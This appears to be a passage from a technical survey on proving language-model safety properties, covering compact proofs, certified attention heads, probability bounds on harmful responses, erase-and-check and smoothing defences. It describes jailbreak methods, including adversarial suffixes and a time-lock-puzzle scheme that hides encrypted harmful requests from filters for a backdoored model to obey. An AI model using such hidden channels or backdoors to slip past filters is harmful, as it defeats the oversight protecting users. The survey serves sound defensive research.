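Their model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward step. The researchers trained 151 copies and found the same algorithm in all of them. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

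There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on every one. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the input 60, 5, 17, 9, for example, it checks all inputs that contain 60, end in 9, and fill the other places using only 60, 9 and one of the other two numbers, such as 60, 5, 5, 9 or 60, 17, 17, 9. If the model answers 60 for all of these, it also answers 60 for the original input. The proof therefore has to consider only combinations of three numbers, at most 64³, or about 262,000.

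Proofs that are shorter still rely on more of the explanation. Where the explanation ignores something, such as the small effect of the last number, the proof assumes the worst case. The table gives the average result over the 151 models for four of the 102 strategies the researchers tried.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
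| Consider combinations of three numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider only pairs | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Consider only pairs, with cruder error bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

These bounds are certain even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation only makes them looser. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a better explanation gives a higher bound with less computation.

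To guarantee refusal, the method would have to prove correct behaviour on every input in the harmful class. A bound on average accuracy is too weak, because a proved accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs only one. The complete check also shows that these models get some inputs wrong.

Scaling is the other difficulty. The attention scores in this model come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very simple, with one pattern about 600 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, larger models will have the same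 problem with compact proofs as with bound propagation.

### Certificates for single attention heads

Interpretability researchers usually describe what an attention head does after watching it on individual inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the description still holds when the embeddings of all the tokens change slightly. The main question is whether the head keeps giving the most attention to the same token.

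They use an extended kind of zonotope that can represent products of queries and keys exactly, and they preserve the rule that attention weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, the weights of three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the three lower limits add up to 1, the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first token has the largest weight. Without the rule, the ranges would also allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

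Earlier work identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice. When every number in the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, they certified head 0.10 on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on only one. When the numbers could change by up to 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence. Both heads have the same label in the literature, but the certificates reveal a difference between them that tests on unchanged inputs could miss.

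However, the certificates don't apply to any rewording of the original sentence. By the paper's measurements, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the regions contain no other sentence of the same length.

Zhang and colleagues also bounded GPT-2's next-token scores, which is closer to a proof of a refusal margin. They certified in 45 of 50 cases that the top token would stay ahead of the other 19 highest-scoring tokens, and in 20 cases that it would stay ahead of the rest of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

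The results for complete models and for layers after the first also rest on weaker evidence. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and needs a bound on its error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their results sound, and searches for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, but the largest error in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum. They also have a strict formula for the error, but on a small test model it gave values at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. Bounds that loose would probably certify much less. The first-layer results don't depend on this estimate.

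An attention pattern is also only one step in producing a response. To use these certificates in a proof of refusal, someone would have to show that a group of heads causes the refusal and that nothing else in the model can override it. In the GPT-2 experiment, even the pair of heads 0.1 and 0.10 passed together on only one of the 60 sentences.

### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Another approach is to build a simpler model that behaves like the original and to verify that. The proof carries over only if there is a bound on how far apart the two can be. Let f(x) be a score that the real model computes and g(x) the simpler model's version of it. The bound has to be

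|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x in the input class.

Both scores in the refusal margin may be off by up to ε, so the proof applies to the real model only if the simpler model's margin is more than 2ε on every input. If the simpler model's smallest margin is 1 and ε is 0.4, the real model's margin is at least 0.2, so the real model also refuses. If ε is 0.6, the real margin could be −0.2, so the proof doesn't establish that the real model refuses.

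Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound of this form for their conversion of a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton. They first rewrite attention as a process that reads one token at a time and keeps a running average. The published formula divides by the total weight twice, so two equally weighted positions with the value 5 would give 2.5 instead of 5. Omitting the last division corrects this.

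They then fill in a large table with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the model's output for the two joined together. If the table has a simple enough structure, a small automaton can reproduce it exactly. Otherwise, the method keeps only the r strongest patterns in the table, and for every text up to the chosen length the automaton's error is at most

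C × η,

where η measures what the simplification discarded and C grows with the length, the vocabulary and r. The paper doesn't work out C for any actual model, so nobody knows whether the bound would be smaller than a typical margin.

This table makes the computation grow exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or more than 6 × 10¹⁸ cells.

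Agarwal and colleagues also bound the total difference between two probability distributions over texts, and propose a test that estimates this difference from samples. Like a bound on average accuracy, this bound is too weak for refusal, because two models can differ by a tiny total amount and still respond in opposite ways to a very rare prompt. The C-RASP programs of Jiang and colleagues have no error bound relative to a trained network.

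### Why a fast filter can't catch everything

An ideal guard classifier would block every prompt that leads the main model to a harmful response and let nearly all innocent prompts through. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if a common cryptographic assumption holds, then for some models no filter can do this while running much faster than the model itself.

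The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The best-known version starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two secret primes. With n = 55, r = 2 and t = 6, the sequence is 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, so the solution is 16. The six squarings raise 2 to the power 64, but someone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24. The remainder of 2²⁴ after division by 55 is also 16. With a 600-digit n and a billion squarings, this shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe that anyone without the primes must do the squarings one after another, even with many processors. A large quantum computer could break this version, but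 researchers have built others that may resist one.

The attack uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent text:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle, computes its solution with the shortcut and uses the solution as a key to encrypt the request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string of bits that looks random.
2. The attacker runs a simple language model that writes innocent prompts, but uses these bits in place of random numbers. If "big" and "large" are equally likely at some point, for example, a 0 selects "big" and a 1 selects "large". When the options aren't equally likely, the algorithm carries unused randomness over to the next word so that no bits are lost.
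3. The main model, which knows the simple model, works out which bits led to each word. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the bits from random ones, so it can't tell the text from an innocent prompt. If it accepts nearly all innocent prompts, it also accepts nearly all prompts like this one, and more training or a better verifier wouldn't change that.

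The theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. This is normal in practice, since a filter as capable as the model would take about as much computation to run and would need its own safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that there are many different innocent prompts, because nothing could be hidden in a short list of permitted ones. Most importantly, it proves only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attacks which once seemed artificial have later caused real damage, citing the theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a model of this kind, although a developer or an intruder could build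 one deliberately.

The result is stronger if the model has a deliberate backdoor that lets it work with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key, even a filter that can run for longer than the model can't recognise the hidden requests unless it can break the encryption.

Filters that read the response have an advantage, because the harmful content may be in plain view. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering responses is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem for response filters covers cases where harm is hard to recognise. In their construction, deciding whether a response is harmful means solving a puzzle too hard for any efficient filter. The theorem therefore barely applies to a response that openly lists the steps for making a weapon.

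Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external filters alone. They prove this for the models they construct and extrapolate to others. They apply this conclusion to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who want to guard AI agents with a separate AI that explains the world but pursues no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues respond that developers would then have little reason to use the untrusted system.

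The result limits which specifications a fast filter can meet. A developer may still be able to prove that a guard classifier flags every text in a class defined by the text itself, such as a list or a regular language. But whether a prompt belongs to the class "every prompt that makes this model respond harmfully" depends on what the model does with it. For the models in the theorem, no fast filter can flag every such prompt and still let innocent prompts through, so a developer cannot prove that one does.

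## Bounding every response to one prompt

A proof about the next token can be extended to a whole response only if the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and most deployed models sample instead. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so even a model that almost always refuses has a tiny probability of writing any harmful text that fits within its length limit. So the claim "this model never gives a harmful response to this prompt" is false for practically every model. It can be true, however, that the probability of a harmful response is at most, say, 1%.

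### The probability of an acceptable response

Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the tokens of a complete response, including the end token. As before, the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

μ(y) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If each token of a 20-token refusal has a probability of 97%, the whole refusal has a probability of 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The remaining 46% belongs to other responses, many of which may be refusals in slightly different words. For a given oracle, the quantity to bound is

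P(acceptable) = the sum of μ(y) over all complete responses y that the oracle accepts.

### Exploring the tree of responses

BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes bounds on this sum for one prompt at a time. They first posted it in December 2025 and have since revised both the method and the experiments. The program builds part of the tree of possible responses. A leaf of this partial tree is open if the program hasn't yet determined whether the oracle accepts the responses that begin that way. At the start, the only leaf is the empty response, with a probability of 1. The program then repeats these steps:

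1. Take the open leaf with the highest probability.
2. If it is a complete response, run the oracle and add the leaf's probability to the accepted or the rejected total.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once and replace the leaf with a new leaf for each possible next token.

Some violations, such as including a forbidden e-mail address, are permanent whatever the model writes next. When an oracle checks for this kind of violation, the program can reject an unfinished response and all its continuations as soon as the violation appears.

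Suppose a user asks which tool is best for breaking into a neighbour's house, and the oracle accepts a response only if it declines and names no tool. In this simplified example, the first forward pass gives three options: "Sorry" with probability 0.80, "No" with 0.15 and "Crowbar" with 0.05. The program rejects "Crowbar" immediately. It then expands "Sorry", after which the model ends the response with probability 0.95 and otherwise continues with "but". The complete response "Sorry" therefore has probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and "Sorry, but" has 0.04. After "No", the model stops with probability 0.80, which gives 0.12 for "No" and 0.03 for "No, but".

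| Forward passes | Accepted | Rejected | Open | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

The lower bound is the accepted total, which assumes that every open response becomes a violation. Adding the open total gives the upper bound, which assumes that they all become refusals. After three passes, the program has proved that the model refuses with a probability of at least 0.88. Whether the probability reaches 0.90 depends on how "Sorry, but" and "No, but" continue. Further computation can't establish 0.99, because the rejected response already limits the probability to 0.95.

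The bounds are sound at every step, even if the user stops the program early, because each complete response is either accepted, rejected or a continuation of exactly one open leaf, so the three totals always add up to 1. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among the new leaves without changing the open total. Running the oracle moves probability from the open total to the accepted or rejected total. The lower bound therefore never falls, and the upper bound never rises.

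The order of expansion affects only the amount of computation. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable leaf first takes the fewest forward passes to leave no incomplete leaf with a probability above a chosen tolerance.

A real vocabulary is too large for the program to store a leaf for every token. At each expansion, it keeps the most probable tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, up to a limit of 500 tokens. It counts everything it discards as permanently open, so the bounds remain valid. However, the first forward pass alone can leave up to 1% of the probability open, so proving a probability of 99.9% would often require keeping more tokens.

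*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents an earlier tool, LLMChecker. It also builds a tree from the most probable tokens, but its results cover only the part of the tree it keeps. If the tool keeps 90% of the probability at each of five steps, that part holds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the total probability. Finding that violations have zero probability there would not rule out violations in the other 41%.

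### What the experiments certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks of 300 prompts each. Every prompt placed a request in an adversarial context. In the privacy task, for example, the instructions described the model as a database assistant restoring corrupted records.

| Task | The oracle rejects a response if | Maximum length | Maximum forward passes |
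|---|---|---|---|
| Complete an e-mail address | it contains one of 3,294 Enron addresses | 16 tokens | 500 |
| Continue a C or C++ program | it matches one of 64 patterns of insecure code | 32 tokens | 2,500 |
| Finish an offensive sentence | a classifier scores any beginning of it as toxic | 32 tokens | 2,500 |

They called a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9, safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9, and open otherwise. "Safe" is a weak label because it allows a violation in up to one response in ten. Someone who sent such a prompt ten times could have a 65% chance of getting at least one violation. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

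| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The privacy task was the easiest to settle. An address is short and the model usually has only a few likely candidates, so the program needed an average of 15 to 26 forward passes and left 6% of cases undecided. For insecure code, it left 46% undecided and certified only 14% as safe. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity, with 32 prompts running at once on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model.

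The comparison program was a sampling verifier, which draws complete responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. Its bounds are also sound, but drawing the same response again doesn't tighten them. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier did. This task was the most favourable to BEAVER because rejecting one toxic beginning also rejects all its continuations. For Gemma-3-12B, the average upper bound on the probability of a non-toxic response was 0.32 with BEAVER and 0.95 with the sampling verifier. For code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts. For privacy, the two programs found almost the same number, though the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes.

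The 300 prompts in each task were a random sample from several thousand combinations of requests and adversarial contexts. The earlier result that at least 42% of such prompts are risky for every model applies only to privacy. For code the lower bound is 27%, and for toxicity it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. All of these bounds hold with 95% confidence.

### Why risk is easier to prove than safety

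To certify a prompt as risky at the 0.9 threshold, the program has to find violations with a total probability of just over 10%, while certifying it as safe requires finding acceptable responses that add up to at least 90%. A stricter standard makes certifying safety much harder. To prove that violations occur less than once in 10,000 responses, the program has to find acceptable responses with a total probability above 99.99%. It can also identify many violations after a few words, but it has to follow an acceptable response to its end because a harmless beginning may still lead to harmful text.

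More computation therefore mostly helps to prove safety. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, which raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from 219 to 6,126. The number of prompts classified as risky rose only from 100 to 108, but the number classified as safe rose from 24 to 93.

Refusals are especially hard to certify because a model can word them in many ways. In another experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues gave ten toxicity prompts to two reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. They sampled 50 chains per prompt, held each chain fixed and computed bounds for the answer that followed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B decided to refuse in 103 chains. The program certified 45 of the resulting answers as safe and 6 as risky, and couldn't decide the other 52. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it certified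 only 1 of 301 such answers as safe and 9 as risky. The probability was spread over many phrasings, each too improbable for the program to explore. The models may well have avoided toxic text in nearly all these cases, but for most of them the program couldn't prove even a 90% probability of that.

Proving safety is more practical when a model nearly always gives the same response. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) computed similar bounds for a small model that plans manufacturing steps, with a vocabulary of only 53 tokens. The plan had to shape a part before refining and finishing it. For a version trained on half of the available data, they proved that the plan follows this order with at least 90% probability for all 2,744 test inputs. For a version trained on 1% of the data, they couldn't prove this for any input.

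Finding no violation does not prove that none exists. Once the training share reached 10%, none of the plans that the program kept had the wrong order, but a discarded plan could still have been wrong. Even for the best-trained version, lowering the cut-off for discarding a token from 0.5% to 0.01% left about 1.9% of the probability unresolved, because the model had spread it over many alternatives that were each very unlikely.

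### Longer responses

The probability of any single response shrinks quickly with its length. If each token has a probability of 97%, a 200-token response has a probability of 0.2%. The program then has to add up the probabilities of a huge number of responses to reach 90%.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how many plausible options a model has for each token. Its branching factor B is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same average uncertainty, so there are effectively about Bᴺ responses of N tokens. Training a model to follow instructions lowered B by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. If B stayed at 1.2, there would be about 340 effective responses of 32 tokens and 83 million of 100 tokens. In the paper's measurements, B usually falls as a response continues, which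 slows this growth, but even a B of 1.05 gives about 40 billion effective responses of 500 tokens. The measurements also leave out the least likely tokens, which hold up to 10% of the probability at each step, and a safety proof must cover those too.

Wadhwa and colleagues keep the problem manageable by capping responses at 16 or 32 tokens and treating a response that reaches the cap as complete. Under the 32-token cap, a response that turns harmful at token 33 counts as acceptable. This matters for refusal because models often write a disclaimer before giving harmful information. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B about robbing a bank, one response contained more than 40 words about the seriousness of the crime before it listed common methods. An oracle given only the first 32 tokens would have missed the list. Spieker and colleagues instead count responses that reach the cap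 as unresolved, which widens the bounds but keeps them valid for the full response.

Reasoning models make the length problem worse because they also generate a chain of thought, which can be very long. A bound for one fixed chain doesn't apply to others. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 7 of the 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

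Temperature and other sampling settings change the probability of every response, so a bound computed for one setting doesn't apply to another. The main experiments with BEAVER used a temperature of 1. Wadhwa and colleagues also verified Qwen3-4B under several other settings, including greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. The table again lists risky, safe and open prompts. The figures for a temperature of 1 come from a repeat run and differ slightly from those above.

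| Setting | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Temperature 0.75 | 102 / 100 / 98 | 45 / 170 / 85 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| Temperature 0.7, likeliest tokens only | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| Greedy | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

A lower temperature concentrates the probability on fewer responses, so the program can settle more prompts. It can also change the model's behaviour. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one response, so the program can settle every prompt. At least 18 code prompts that were risky at a temperature of 1 became safe this way.

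A guarantee for greedy decoding can therefore be misleading about a model that samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) reports tests of five models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A judge model decided which responses were harmful, and part of the increase may come from its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for about 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless.

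To rely on a bound, a developer has to keep the sampling settings fixed as well as the parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change both.

### A bound on one side only

Nazeri and colleagues compute their lower bound on the probability of harm by searching the same kind of tree for violations only and adding up the probabilities of those they find. To guide the search, they compute the direction that separates the model's hidden states for 64 harmful responses from those for 64 harmless ones. The program then favours beginnings that are fairly probable and whose hidden states point in the harmful direction. A poor choice of direction makes the search less effective but can't make the bound wrong, because the program adds only the model's own probabilities for violations it has found.

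In the experiments, responses could have up to 128 tokens, and the search had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. When Llama-3.2-3B was asked about the ingredients of an explosive, ordinary sampling with the same budget found no violations. The search proved lower bounds on the probability of a violation, from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a temperature of 0.2 to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at a temperature of 1.

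These lower bounds can be far below the true probability. In one run, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for ways to rob a bank and sampled its responses at a temperature of 1. Violations made up 8.6% of the samples, but the proved lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁹, some 20 million times smaller. A bound that small is little help in judging how dangerous a model is, since softmax gives every possible violation some probability. The harmful responses that the search finds are more useful, because developers can train the model to avoid them.

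Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each combination of two tasks and two models. Their version certified 51 of the 200 cases as risky, while BEAVER certified 92.

### One wording and one oracle

Each of these bounds applies to one exact prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no adversarial intent, could change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

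None of the three tasks used to test BEAVER measured refusal, because a model could give an acceptable response without refusing. It could invent a wrong e-mail address in the privacy task, write secure code in the code task, or finish the sentence politely in the toxicity task. The word lists that Nazeri and colleagues used as oracles would misclassify a refusal as harmful if it mentioned a listed word.

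BEAVER accepts any deterministic oracle, so a developer could replace these tests with a judge model that classifies each response as a refusal or not. The bounds would then apply to the judge's labels, including the wrong ones.

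## Procedures around the model that give a guarantee

The proofs described so far analyse a given model, either through its parameters or through the probabilities it computes. A developer can also add a procedure around the model and prove a property of that procedure. For example, software can compare each prompt with a list of forbidden ones and print a fixed refusal whenever it finds a match. This guarantees refusal for every listed prompt, whatever the model's parameters are, and the proof doesn't get harder as the model grows. Permission policies apply the same idea to an agent's actions. Other procedures cover far more than a list, and one gives a bound that holds for every possible prompt.

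### Erase-and-check

A harmful request followed by any text of up to 20 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ different prompts. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cover all of them with 21 checks. Their procedure, erase-and-check, needs a filter, which can be any program that labels a text as harmful or harmless. The software runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the software blocks the prompt. The proof takes three lines:

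1. Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and suppose an attacker appends a tokens to it, where a is at most d.
2. Erase-and-check tries every number of removed tokens from 0 to d, so at some point it removes exactly a tokens and is left with P.
3. The filter flags P, so the software blocks the attacker's prompt.

The proof makes no assumption about the added text, so it also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet. Unlike a black-box verifier, erase-and-check doesn't have to try every prompt, because it determines the outcome itself.

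Kumar and colleagues built one filter by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, and another by instructing Llama 2 to label prompts. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set, but a search program got every one past it by appending 12 tokens chosen to fool it. With erase-and-check around the same filter, adding up to d tokens cannot get any of these requests through.

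The guarantee covers only requests that the filter flags in their original form. The Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, so Kumar and colleagues certify 92% of them, and an attacker can get the other 8% past the filter without adding any text. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test, but this shows only, with 95% confidence, that it misses less than about 3% of harmful requests from the same source. The test was also fairly easy because it included no borderline requests. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts when asked for "safe and useful prompts", on subjects such as solar energy or the life of Marie Curie.

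### The cost of more checks

If the attacker can only append text, the software needs d + 1 checks. If the attacker can also insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, the software has to check the prompt with each block of up to d tokens removed in turn. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the software has to do this for every combination of up to d tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a 40-token prompt.

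| Where the attacker adds tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4.6 million | 620 billion |

For prompts of about 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took at most 0.3 seconds to cover a block of up to 30 tokens. Covering scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds for two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. When Kumar and colleagues checked only a random 30% of the shortened versions, they caught over 90% of the attacks in their tests, but this shortcut loses the guarantee because the software may skip the one version that would reveal the attack.

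Each check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If every check had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 611 checks about 46%. In the experiments with appended text, the Llama 2 filter let through about 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT 98%. DistilBERT's share fell less as the number of checks grew, probably because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts.

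Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect filter. "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" becomes a harmful request when the software removes the last word. The procedure has to block the original request, because "shelter" is one of the additions that the guarantee covers.

### Voting over altered copies

Attackers often find effective additions by automated search, and the resulting strings of gibberish tend to stop working after small changes. *SmoothLLM* (2023) uses this weakness. The software makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each copy at random, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability α, and a tie counts as a refusal, the probability that the vote ends in a refusal is

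the sum of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ over all t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.9 gives a refusal in more than 99.9% of votes. But an α of 0.3 gives a refusal in only 15%, so voting makes a weak defence weaker.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't tell us what α is for a given attack. *SmoothLLM* assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that success rates fell gradually instead. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was roughly

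0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and they read both numbers off the fitted curve. In their example, the attacker wrote 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, the software changes 24 characters at random, k is 6 and ε is 5%. About 97.8% of copies then have at least six changes in the attacker's part, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.93. With ten copies, the formula puts the chance that the attack wins the vote at about 0.002%.

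That result requires the 5% to hold for each attack separately, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra measure an average over many attacks. If 5% of attacks survived every alteration and the rest survived none, the average would be the same, but those 5% would win every vote. The method does not prevent an attacker from searching for them.

### From a vote margin to a certified radius

Hiding words at random instead of changing characters makes it possible to prove a bound without assuming anything about how fragile attacks are. The bound is a certified radius, a number of tokens that an attacker can change without being able to change the result.

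Suppose the user's part of a prompt has n tokens. For each copy, the software keeps k of them, chosen at random, and hides the rest. Let p be the probability that the model refuses such a copy. An attacker now replaces r of the n tokens. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Such a copy looks exactly the same as before the attack, so the model treats it in the same way. In the worst case, the model complies with all the other copies, which make up a share of 1 − ρ. The probability of a refusal is therefore still at least p − (1 − ρ). The majority continues to refuse if this is more than ½, which means that

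p > 3/2 − ρ.

Suppose the software keeps 4 tokens of a 20-token request in each copy, and the model refuses 95% of the copies. If the attacker replaces two tokens, ρ is 3,060/4,845, or 0.63, and the model still refuses at least 58% of the copies. If the attacker replaces three, ρ falls to 0.49 and the guaranteed share of refusals is only 44%, so the certified radius is 2.

Since p can't exceed 1, the condition can only hold if ρ is more than ½. A single replaced token appears in a fraction k/n of the copies, so the software must hide more than half the prompt to certify against even one replacement. A model given so little of a request may not detect that the request is harmful, and will struggle to answer harmless questions.

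Erase-and-check can certify longer additions than a majority vote over the same shortened prompts because it needs only one flagged version. Kumar and colleagues show that the vote could certify at most d/2 appended tokens instead of d, since with a longer addition, more than half of the versions would still contain some of the attacker's text. One flagged version is enough for safety because attackers try to make harmful prompts look harmless and have little reason to do the opposite.

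### A certificate for Llama-3

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied hiding and voting to Llama-3-8B in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They first fine-tuned the model on prompts with hidden tokens so that it would still recognise harmful requests. The software hides parts of the user's text but never the developer's instructions.

In tests where the software kept 70% of the tokens, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and two other attacks succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. The average response time rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds. It is less clear how much usefulness the model lost, because the paper reports its accuracy at this setting as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, both described as results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

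These success rates describe the attacks that the researchers tried. The paper also reports certified radii, which would cover every attack of a given size, but they rest on an error. The proof arrives at the condition derived above, while the theorem and the algorithm use

p > 1 − ρ.

This weaker condition guarantees only that some copies still lead to a refusal, not that most do. For example, a model might refuse everything unless it sees one particular token. If the software keeps 70% of the tokens, an attacker who puts that token into the prompt gets it into 70% of the copies, so the model complies with most of them. The published condition would still certify this model against the change, since p is 1 and 1 − ρ is 0.7. The paper describes such a model when it discusses how precise the bound is.

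The table compares the reported radii with the largest ones that the correct condition allows, even if the model refuses every copy of the original prompt.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

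At the recommended setting of 70%, the method certifies nothing, although it may still work well against known attacks. Certifying a few tokens would cut the number of MMLU questions the model answers correctly by about half.

Even a corrected radius would mainly cover replaced tokens. The paper's threat model includes insertions and deletions, but its proof compares two prompts of equal length, position by position. Inserting one token near the beginning shifts all the later ones, so nearly every position may differ.

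Cheng and colleagues also call their certificate "deterministic". It does cover every change within its radius, but it depends on p, which they estimated from 100,000 random copies with 99.9% confidence. For each prompt, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high and the certificate wrong. Calculating p exactly would require running the model on every possible copy. This would be practical for the 20-token example, which has only 4,845 copies, but not for a 100-token prompt with 70 tokens kept, which has about 3 × 10²⁵.

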